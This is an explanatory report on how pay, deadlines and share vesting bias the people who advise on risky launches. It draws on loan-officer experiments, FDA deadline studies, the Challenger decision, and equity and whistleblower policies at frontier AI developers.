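Volume pay resembles a launch bonus, because the officer is paid for approving a loan whether or not it is repaid. Officers on the baseline scheme approved 72% of applications, and volume pay raised that by about 8 points. The extra approvals included both good and bad loans. Officers on volume pay still turned down about one application in six, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers cared about their reputations or careers, even in an experiment.

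Paying loan officers for results made them more discerning. They approved almost as many loans overall, but their approval rate for loans that ended in default was 11 percentage points lower. The bank would have earned between $149 and $176 more on each approved loan, about 3% of the size of a typical loan. The default estimate is less certain than the profit estimate, because it falls to 6 points and could be due to chance when the researchers compare decisions by the same officer and on the same file.

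Pay affected how much of each file officers read as well as what they decided. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees to read each section of a file beyond the basic details, out of an allowance they could otherwise keep. They spent about 2 rupees per file under the baseline scheme, and results pay raised this by 0.8 to 1.2 rupees. One of the paper's tables gives the same figures as extra sections read, which would make the effect three times as large.

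Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. An officer a quarter of the way from the top of the range for effort read about 45% more of each file than one a quarter of the way from the bottom, while switching from baseline to results pay raised reading by about 23%. Younger officers and those from private banks, who probably had more to gain from a promotion, also read more. The researchers couldn't assign age or employer at random, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that Ruth's choice of evaluator may matter as much as how she pays him.

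### What happens when the money comes later

In some sessions the researchers paid officers three months late. Under results pay, the delay eliminated the extra effort, and officers spent no more on reading files than those on the baseline scheme. The difference between prompt and late payment is unlikely to be due to chance.

The delay also seems to have weakened the effect of volume pay. In the sessions where information cost money, loans approved under prompt volume pay earned the bank $166 less each than loans approved under the baseline scheme. When the pay came three months later, the shortfall was $55. That improvement is of borderline statistical significance, and officers still approved far more loans than under the baseline. If it is real, making Dana wait a few months after a launch before she can sell shares should somewhat weaken her bias toward an early launch, even if the company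 learns nothing in those months.

The researchers already knew which loans had gone bad, so the three-month wait gave them no new information. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of deferral without its main benefit. It also compared deferred results pay with results pay on the day of the decision, which Ruth can't offer. Her realistic options are late results pay and immediate volume pay. Loans approved under late results pay earned about $100 more each than loans approved under immediate volume pay, but the margins of error are about as large as the difference. Three months is also short compared with the years for which large companies defer bonuses, and the evidence on those longer deferrals comes from observational studies.

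The researchers also tested something like a clawback. They gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, to keep unless losses on bad loans used it up. These officers put in a little more effort and approved slightly fewer loans than other officers paid by results, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 200 rupees were worth about $4.50, or a little over an hour and a half of the typical officer's wages. The $500,000 clause in Dana's contract would presumably have a stronger effect, if the company could enforce it.

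### Do people come to believe what pays them?

Leila, who stood to gain $20,000 from an early release, had a reason to doubt the 0.1% chance of disaster. Ruth can use checks and penalties if the money changes only what Leila says, but a penalty for lying won't apply if it changes what Leila believes, because she will pass on her error in good faith.

In the bank experiment, officers also scored each application's credit risk, and the researchers told them that the scores would not affect their pay. Officers on volume pay gave scores about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable than officers on the baseline scheme did. Cole and colleagues conclude that incentives distort even experienced officers' perception of risk. They mention wishful thinking, which other researchers have documented in laboratory experiments, as one explanation. But officers on volume pay might also have read less of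 each file and so found fewer problems, or raised scores to avoid approving loans they had just marked down.

The finding is shaky. When the researchers compare scores by the same officer and on the same application, the difference drops from 0.15 to 0.006 standard deviations, and the second estimate is about twice as precise. The experiment gives fairly strong evidence that volume pay changed which loans officers approved, but little evidence that it changed what they thought of the loans.

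The auditors in Gujarat were probably not deceiving themselves either, at least when they reported readings they had never taken. Duflo and colleagues describe a psychological argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, whatever the rules. The audit firms that worked under both arrangements are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because their reports changed when the incentives did. Even with pay for accuracy, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, against 14% on the return visits. Some leniency may have survived, but the factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, while the return visits were a surprise.

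To tell whether people believe their advice or are only pretending to, a researcher would have to reward accuracy so well that they lose money by pretending, and then see whether they still lean towards the answer that benefits them. The bank's officers received no reward for their risk scores, so they lost nothing by inflating them. Imre's judgement of a borderline test result is more like a risk score than a chemical reading, so this is the more important gap for release advice.

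### Telling Ruth about the shares

A cheaper remedy is to leave advisers' pay alone and make them disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. At Ruth's company, Dana might have to state at the top of each recommendation how many shares she holds and when she can next sell them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount a biased adviser's advice as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. An adviser who has disclosed her conflict may feel entitled to push her own interest, and if she expects the listener to discount her advice, she has a reason to exaggerate more.

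Suppose, for illustration, that Dana would normally recommend a date ten days too early, and Ruth, who doesn't know about Dana's shares, adds four days out of general caution. The release is six days early. After declaring her shares, Dana recommends a date twenty days too early, and Ruth adds twelve. The release is now eight days early, even though Ruth corrects three times as much as before. In the model of Grenadier and colleagues, the decision-maker always works out the right correction. If real decision-makers correct too little, advice biased toward early release will make releases early on average.

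The three researchers followed this up in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examining the feeling of entitlement and strategic exaggeration as separate mechanisms in two of the studies. Researchers have also found that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while making them feel more pressure to follow it. That pressure is probably a bigger problem for a patient advised by a surgeon than for a chief executive advised by a product manager.

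Later experiments don't all agree. In some, disclosure did less harm or even helped when advisers got feedback, faced sanctions or had norms to live up to. Ruth could provide all three. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients what jars of coins were worth. The advisers had a motive to overstate the value of one jar, but they also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Dana has no competitors, because Ruth has only one product manager for the model.

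Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the disagreement and sided with the pessimists. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point fits a release decision. Dana is an able colleague who probably means it when she says the model is ready, and nobody in Ruth's company thinks she is a liar. Ruth can't work out from a line about Dana's shares how many days to add.

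Ruth may benefit more from the information if she acts on it before asking for advice. If she knows that Dana's next chance to sell is on 10 March, she can wait until 11 March to ask, or ask someone who isn't selling.

### From audits and loans to model releases

The return visits in Gujarat worked because someone else could check whether a pollution reading was correct by measuring again a few days later. Parts of a safety evaluation can be checked in the same way. If Imre's team reports that a model broke into 3 of 40 test networks, a second team can run the same version against the same networks, and the company could afford to recheck a random fifth of all results. It could then pay Imre partly for accuracy, although it would really be paying him for agreeing with the second team, even when both teams' tests miss the same fault.

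Nobody can measure whether four more weeks of testing are worth the delay, even afterwards, because the company sees only what happens with the release date it chose.

Bad outcomes were also common in both experiments. Two of every six loan files were bad, so under results pay a careful reader could earn up to 200 rupees more per session than someone who approved everything, or about 33 rupees per file. If one file in a thousand had been bad, careful reading would have been worth a tenth of a rupee per file. To restore the 33-rupee incentive, the bank would have had to charge about 33,000 rupees for a bad loan, or seven weeks of the typical officer's salary. At an AI developer, results pay might make staff more careful about faults that customers run into every week, but it would do almost nothing about a disaster with a 0.1% chance unless the penalty were larger than most people could pay.

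A developer also makes few release decisions. Duflo and colleagues could see that auditors had changed because they had more than 13,000 readings to compare. Ruth might release five models in a year, each in different market conditions, so she could not tell whether a new pay scheme had made Dana's dates more truthful.

The stakes also differ. Cole and colleagues think career motives would be stronger in a real bank than in their experiment. Dana's shares could tempt her much more than a few rupees tempted the officers, but her reputation could also restrain her more. The auditors in Gujarat are the better guide here because they audited for a living, and many of their reports were still false.

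Gujarat also had enough interchangeable auditors for random assignment to work. More than 30 firms took part each year, and more wanted to join than the researchers could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and each needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning a client's affairs is expensive, as in financial auditing, an outside body should assign auditors for more than a year at a time. An AI evaluator assigned for that long would know the model much better, but would also have more time to become friendly with the people who built it.

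## Observational studies: pay, deadlines and safety in other industries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides when a new drug can go on sale, as Ruth decides when to release a model. Its reviewers hold no shares in the companies whose drugs they review, but they have worked to deadlines since 1992. Researchers can check what later happened to the drugs they approved just before a deadline. Other researchers have compared companies' safety records with the pay of their chief executives and the standing of their risk officers. Nobody assigned the deadlines or the pay at random, so each study leaves some doubt about what caused the outcomes.

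### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a drug. A law passed that year let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines. It had six months to review a priority drug, one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months to review any other. After 1997 the 12-month limit was cut to 10. If the FDA missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

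*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) linked drug approvals just before the FDA's review deadline to later safety problems. A follow-up covering more years, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first estimated the chance, in each month of a review, that the FDA would approve a drug it hadn't yet approved. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance in month six was about eight times as high as in month four and twelve times as high as in month eight. Before 1992, month six had been unusually slow. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, approvals in month 10 jumped too. The deadlines almost certainly caused this bunching.

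They then followed 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. The table compares those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. The plausible ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
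| Company stopped selling some dose or form | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The FDA and the manufacturers also issued about 1.7 times as many safety alerts for the last-minute drugs. The ranges for withdrawals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so we can be fairly confident that the odds of withdrawal were higher, but not that they were seven times higher.

Any harm from deadlines most likely comes from rushing the end of a review, when reviewers consult outside experts and settle the label, which tells doctors the dose and the dangers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time for both. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under a deadline were less likely to go before an expert committee than drugs reviewed without a deadline. They also point out that, as with an AI release, everyone sees a delay at once, while the damage from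 haste is uncertain and takes years to show.

The main doubt is whether the last-minute drugs were already riskier. Reviewers may have taken until the deadline because they had worries about a drug. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of existing treatments, the company's experience and the year, and they matched similar drugs. These methods can't remove a difference that only the reviewers could see.

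FDA officials disputed the 2008 finding within months in a letter to the journal that had published it, and the original researchers defended it in a reply. In the 2012 paper, the size of the effect varies with the method, but none of the checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Two of the officials who had signed the letter later worked on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). It used the agency's internal records and found that priority drugs and drugs that already carried a boxed warning were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Few other factors that are easy to count during a review predicted these problems. The researchers, who were FDA staff assessing their own agency's reviews, concluded that better use of the existing data might not have prevented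 them.

A Yale team led by Joseph Ross examined the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, Drug Discovery Trends reported. About a third had a safety problem after approval. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to the deadline, according to Patient Care Online. The team found fewer problems among drugs approved in under 200 days, though those may simply have been the easier drugs to review. The link between last-minute approval and later safety problems looks real, since researchers outside the agency have found it in more than one set of drugs, but it is still unclear how much of it the rush itself caused.

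### Rushing without a deadline

Drug regulators also hurry without being told to. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers several decades of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 18.6% of them, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. American regulators approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian regulators in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither did so before the other's holiday.

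Formal targets can't explain this, because the agencies' deadlines run from the date of each application and the FDA counts its yearly output to the end of September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to clear pending work before a new period starts.

Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs for the same diseases approved in the same years. This estimate is firm for Europe but borderline for the United States. December drugs also drew more reports when the December rush was bigger. In the United States, each December drug drew about 10% more reports when December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points.

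Cohen and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which is evidence against reviewers saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs due for a decision in December were no more dangerous than others, so companies did not seem to be timing their applications to catch tired reviewers. A popular drug can also look dangerous because the number of reports rises with the number of patients, but the American result held after the researchers adjusted for market size.

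Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush caused 1,400 or more deaths a year, assuming the extra drugs would have been approved anyway after a more careful review. But if regulators are normally too cautious, some patients gained from getting a drug sooner. The researchers couldn't measure that gain, so the additional side effects don't prove that the rush did more harm than good.

None of these reviewers had shares or a launch bonus, so a flat salary wouldn't keep the week before Christmas from affecting Imre's advice. Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. An agency could limit approvals in any month to twice the recent average, or it could hold drugs approved in a rush for a second review in early January. An AI developer could adopt the second remedy with little effort by having someone reread any release approval given in the last days of a quarter before it takes effect.

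### Shares that vest this quarter

Dana wanted a launch before 10 March, when she could sell shares. The closest evidence from public companies is about when chief executives' shares vest.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) uses the shares and options due to vest in a given quarter, instead of comparing executives who sell with those who don't. That comparison would be misleading because a chief executive who knows that her company has run out of good projects may sell her shares and cut investment for that reason. The company fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so they probably have nothing to do with its current prospects.

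Edmans and colleagues found that companies invested less when more shares and options were due to vest. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount vesting was associated with a drop in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or 11% of the average rate of investment. At a company with $10 billion in assets, that would be about $20 million. In the same quarters, companies gave more optimistic profit forecasts, and analysts raised theirs.

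Edmans and three other co-authors applied the same idea to company news in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018). They counted news that companies can time as they like, and found about 20% more of it in months when the chief executive's shares were due to vest. Companies released less of it in the months just before and after, which suggests that they were moving announcements rather than having more to announce. The extra news was good, and the share price rose for a while, during which the chief executives sold shares.

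Ladika and Sautner reached a similar conclusion about investment with a different method in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020). In the mid-2000s, a change in American accounting rules led hundreds of companies to let their executives' options vest early, for reasons that had little to do with investment. These executives could cash in sooner, and they cut investment.

This is the best evidence in any industry that the date of a share sale can shift the date of something else. However, it concerns chief executives, who can move an announcement on their own authority, while Dana can only recommend. A company can also announce a model in the month when shares vest and release it later, so the announcement date can move without changing the release date. The effect on a release date is likely to be strongest when the launch is the news that investors are waiting for.

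### Options and product recalls

Shares lose value when a launch goes wrong, but an option's value can't fall below zero. Suppose the share price is $100, and Dana has options to buy at $100. Launching now would take the price to $130 if it went well and $70 if it went badly, while waiting would take it to $105 for certain. If she held a share, she would do better on average by launching now than by waiting as long as the risk of failure was below 42%, but with an option that threshold would be 83%.

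Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, looked for this effect in product recalls. They studied companies in two industries that the FDA regulates and measured the share of each chief executive's pay that came as options, averaged over two years. Companies where options made up more of the pay were more likely to have a later recall and had more recalls. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a press account quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). This appears to be a relative increase, which would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%.

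The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job a long time. Founders run several frontier AI developers, so the result may apply less to them, although it does not cover the options of the staff who advise them.

Fast growth may explain both the options and the recalls. A recall is also an imperfect sign of carelessness, because a conscientious company may recall a product that another would keep selling. Adam Wowak said that options aren't always to blame for a recall. He and his colleagues didn't study ordinary shares, which he thought might be a more balanced incentive because their owners lose money when a risk goes wrong.

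### The standing of the risk officer

Imre may soften his advice if his manager is judged on launches. The 2008 financial crisis let researchers test whether such incentives matter, because it revealed within months which banks had taken too much risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. For an earlier version of the study, they gathered the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies. The index includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was one of its top executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

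Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a bank with a higher score one year tended to have lower tail risk the next.

A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would wrongly appear to have reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that never changes, and adjusted for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also tried to account for the possibility that risk affects controls as well as the reverse. Their results could still be misleading if a board became more cautious and strengthened its risk management at the same time.

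In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. The banks had chosen their own reporting lines, so other differences between them may explain the result.

Not all the evidence is favourable. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied large American banks over roughly the same years as Ellul and Yerramilli and found that those which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the riskier new derivatives. They attribute this partly to the new officers seeing their job as getting the best return for a given risk, and partly to other managers feeling freer to take risks once somebody else was responsible for managing them.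 Creating a safety post may therefore do little good on its own, or even some harm. If Ruth appoints a head of safety and the product team stops worrying about safety because it is now his job, she may end up with less safety than before.

### Deferral, clawback and what banks did next

After the financial crisis, regulators tried to correct bankers' incentives by law. From 2011, European Union rules made banks defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who could put the bank at risk, usually for three years or more, and 60% of the largest bonuses. Britain went further, requiring its banks from 2015 to be able to reclaim a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. It later made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years to receive their full bonuses. In October 2025 the British regulators cut that wait to four years, partly to help banks in Britain compete.

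In the experiment with Indian loan officers, delaying results pay by three months eliminated the extra effort it had produced. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows how a legal requirement to delay bankers' pay could fail for a similar reason. Bankers value money less if they have to wait for it, so a bank has to promise them more to get the same care. If the required delay is long, the bank may find it cheaper to settle for less care. In the model, a moderate delay reliably helps only if the banker could get a good job elsewhere, and a very long one always backfires.

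Evidence from banks is mixed. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks became less risky after Britain introduced its pay code, and that more of their chief executives left voluntarily. But regulators were also making banks hold more capital in those years, and it's hard to separate the effects of the two policies.

The evidence is clearer that banks adjust the parts of pay that a rule doesn't cover. In 2014 the European Union capped bonuses at the level of salary, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Some banks responded by paying "role-based allowances", which they counted as salary, but the European Banking Authority objected that most of those it examined were really bonuses. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) found in *Compensation Regulation in Banking* that banks raised fixed pay to make up for the cap, and found no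 sign that they took less risk.

This kind of adjustment also weakens deferral. Suppose a banker earns a $200,000 salary and a $400,000 bonus, and the bank defers 40% of the bonus, or $160,000. If a cap leads the bank to pay $300,000 of each, his total pay is the same, but the bank can withhold only $120,000 when a loan goes bad. An AI developer that deferred Dana's launch bonus and raised her salary to make up for it would also have less to take back.

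Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, found that companies outside banking which adopted a clawback did less to inflate their profits through accounting, but more through business decisions such as cutting research. Most American clawbacks at the time applied when a company had to correct its accounts, so managers could switch to those decisions without triggering the clause. At an AI developer, a clawback triggered only by a publicly reported incident could make staff more concerned with keeping incidents out of the news than with preventing them.

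In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and perhaps worse. Many of those executives kept their shares and lost a great deal of money, so they seem to have believed the risks were worth taking.

### The night before Challenger

The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* followed, almost hour by hour, what happened to one recommendation to delay the launch as it passed up the organisation. Statistics can't show this for a particular piece of advice. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It published its report that June.

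The shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber rings. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, and its engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal properly. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C). On the evening of 27 January, with temperatures below freezing forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a telephone conference with the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA).

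| Who | Position | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson | Engineers at Thiokol | Argued against launching below 53°F |
| Robert Lund | Thiokol's vice-president for engineering | Recommended delay, then changed his mind |
| Jerald Mason | Lund's superior at Thiokol | Told Lund to put on his "management hat" |
| Allan McDonald | Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site | Argued for delay |
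| Lawrence Mulloy | NASA's manager for the boosters | Challenged the engineers' evidence |
| Stanley Reinartz | Mulloy's superior at NASA | Didn't tell the officials in charge of the launch |

Thiokol first recommended delaying the launch. After Mulloy and another NASA manager objected strongly, the company's staff talked privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their case for delay. Mason then asked only the managers for a decision, and all four, including Lund, agreed to launch. Lund later told the commission that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove it was safe.

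Thiokol depended on NASA for the contract, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA also had reasons to hurry. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990, and it had already postponed this flight several times.

Reinartz told the director of his own NASA centre about the discussion, but neither he nor Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, who took the final decision. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody from NASA's safety staff took part in the call. At the centre that managed the boosters, the safety office reported to the people whose hardware it was supposed to check.

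The engineers weakened their case by showing only the flights with damaged seals. One of those had launched at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. A day's delay might have given someone time to make that comparison. An evaluator who tells Ruth that a model failed three tests should likewise tell her how many it passed, and under what conditions.

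In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan agreed with the commission on how the warning travelled but disagreed on why NASA's managers discounted it. She argued that over several years managers and engineers had accepted a little more seal damage after each safe flight, following the rules each time, until damage looked normal. In her view, the managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, a board-level reporting line would have taken the warning to more senior people, but they might have read the evidence the same way Mulloy did.

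McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened that evening. Thiokol then took away some of their responsibilities and gave McDonald a senior job again only after members of Congress protested.

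## Company records: pay and reporting lines at frontier AI developers

Nobody has questioned everyone involved in a release decision at an AI developer and published their answers, as the Rogers commission could for the call about *Challenger*. Public information about staff pay and release decisions comes from the companies' statements and stock-market filings, from journalists, who often rely on unnamed people or leaked documents, and from former staff. As of December 2026, much more is public about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

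### How much of the pay is in shares

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees, and its stock pay totaled about 46% of its revenue. Google's average when it went public was about a sixth as much, after adjusting for inflation.

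The average share award is probably higher than what a typical employee gets, because a few researchers with very large awards can pull it up. The median isn't public. Salaries for many OpenAI jobs start at over $200,000. An employee with a $300,000 salary who also received the average award would get five-sixths of her pay in shares.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no shares in the company and took a salary of $76,001 in 2024, according to Fore. Staff who advise on a release can therefore have a larger direct stake in the share price than Altman, who makes the decision. He may still want an early release for other reasons, such as his reputation or his investments elsewhere.

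Anthropic had to publish more because it listed on the stock market in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the filing that outstanding stock options at the end of June were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and that about half of that had vested. This averages $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September. Few employees will have close to that amount, because Anthropic had only about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and the early ones got their options when the company was worth far less. The filing doesn't show how the options are divided among staff, so an outsider can't tell what a safety evaluator holds.

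The average exercise price of these options was $2.89, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. The share price would have to fall by more than 96% before the options protected staff from further losses, so the options now give staff much the same incentives as shares.

Google DeepMind pays staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta pays partly in its own. Alphabet and Meta are each worth trillions of dollars and earn most of their money from advertising. In Leila's example, the March release would add $25,000 to her $5 million in shares. A launch that earned the same $5 billion at a $4 trillion company would add only about $6,000 to an evaluator's $5 million in shares. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and has other large businesses.

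Listed American companies must publish the pay of their top executives, and most must also publish the pay of their median employee. They don't have to publish pay figures for their safety teams.

### When staff can sell

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, according to press reports. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale in which holders including current and former employees sold about $4.7 billion of shares at $25.91 each, IBTimes UK reported. Anthropic listed seven months later at more than three times that price.

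Anthropic's listing replaced these occasional sales with a timetable. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the main terms. Most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and the largest holders can't for up to a year, with some early exceptions. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Eligible staff can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

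If Leila worked there with $5 million in vested shares, she could sell $500,000 of them on the first day, $1.75 million after the results, and the rest by May 2027. Good news just before the results would therefore be worth more to her than the same news in June. The restrictions exist mainly to stop a rush of sales from depressing the price and do little to make staff bear later losses. If a model came out on the day of the listing and any disaster were equally likely at any time in the next five years, about 90% of the risk would fall after Leila could sell all her shares.

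Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that the founders planned to sell about 3.4 million shares each in the listing, which would have brought each of them about $280 million at the final price. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, and they can sell or give away up to 98% without losing their votes. A founder who sold or gave away the full 98% would keep their say over the company but bear only 2% of any later fall in the value of their original holding.

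Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027. OpenAI's staff will then have a similar set of dates to consider.

### Cliffs and retention bonuses

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the cliff, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The stated reason, according to the Wall Street Journal, was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had any shares. Nusca attributed the change to competition for staff and reported that xAI had made a similar one in the summer of 2025.

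Whatever the motive, the change reduces the financial risk of giving unwelcome advice. Under the old rule, an evaluator who quarrelled with his manager in his fifth month risked losing all the shares he had been promised. Now he would keep those that had vested but still risk losing the rest, which is usually most of the grant.

Retention bonuses have the opposite effect, because staff have to stay to collect them. In August 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers, including safety staff, special awards spread over two years. In June, Altman had claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large.

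None of the five companies appears to have published a rule that links ordinary staff's pay to safety, such as a bonus for finding faults or a clawback after an incident. They may have private rules, and managers can reward careful testing in annual reviews even without a formal rule. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether delaying a launch helps or hurts an evaluator's review.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

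For several years, OpenAI could threaten departing staff with the loss of their vested shares. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. They could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign or broke the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares at stake were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

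Altman responded within a day or so. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, some of which bore his signature. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former staff from share sales, and shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them.

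Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise in return. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of that company's severance agreements had included similar promises, and said it would not enforce them.

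Dana's clawback took money from her if a release caused harm, whereas OpenAI's clause would have taken money from people who criticised the company, including those who told the public that a model had been released too soon. The clause bound people only after they had left. But an evaluator still at the company who knew about it would know that he couldn't resign and explain why without risking his savings, which weakens his position in an argument about a release date.

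We can't measure how much criticism the agreements prevented, because former employees who said nothing may have had no criticism to make. Some senior staff apparently never received such an agreement.

### A resignation before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

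He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning was about the whole industry, so those shares would also lose value if investors took it seriously. Neither he nor Anthropic has said what he gave up, but it was probably a large sum at that autumn's prices.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He was willing to give up equity to speak freely, but his case isn't evidence that anyone's equity had affected a release. Nor is it evidence about any colleagues who shared his worries but stayed until their shares vested, or because they thought they could do more from inside.

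### Rules for staff who speak up

OpenAI replaced its exit agreements with a written policy for raising concerns. The October version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern proves unfounded, and leaves staff free to report to the authorities. A later, expanded version treats AI safety as a category separate from misconduct. This matters for release dates because rushing a test usually breaks no rule. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, called the expanded policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It had advised OpenAI on the earlier version.

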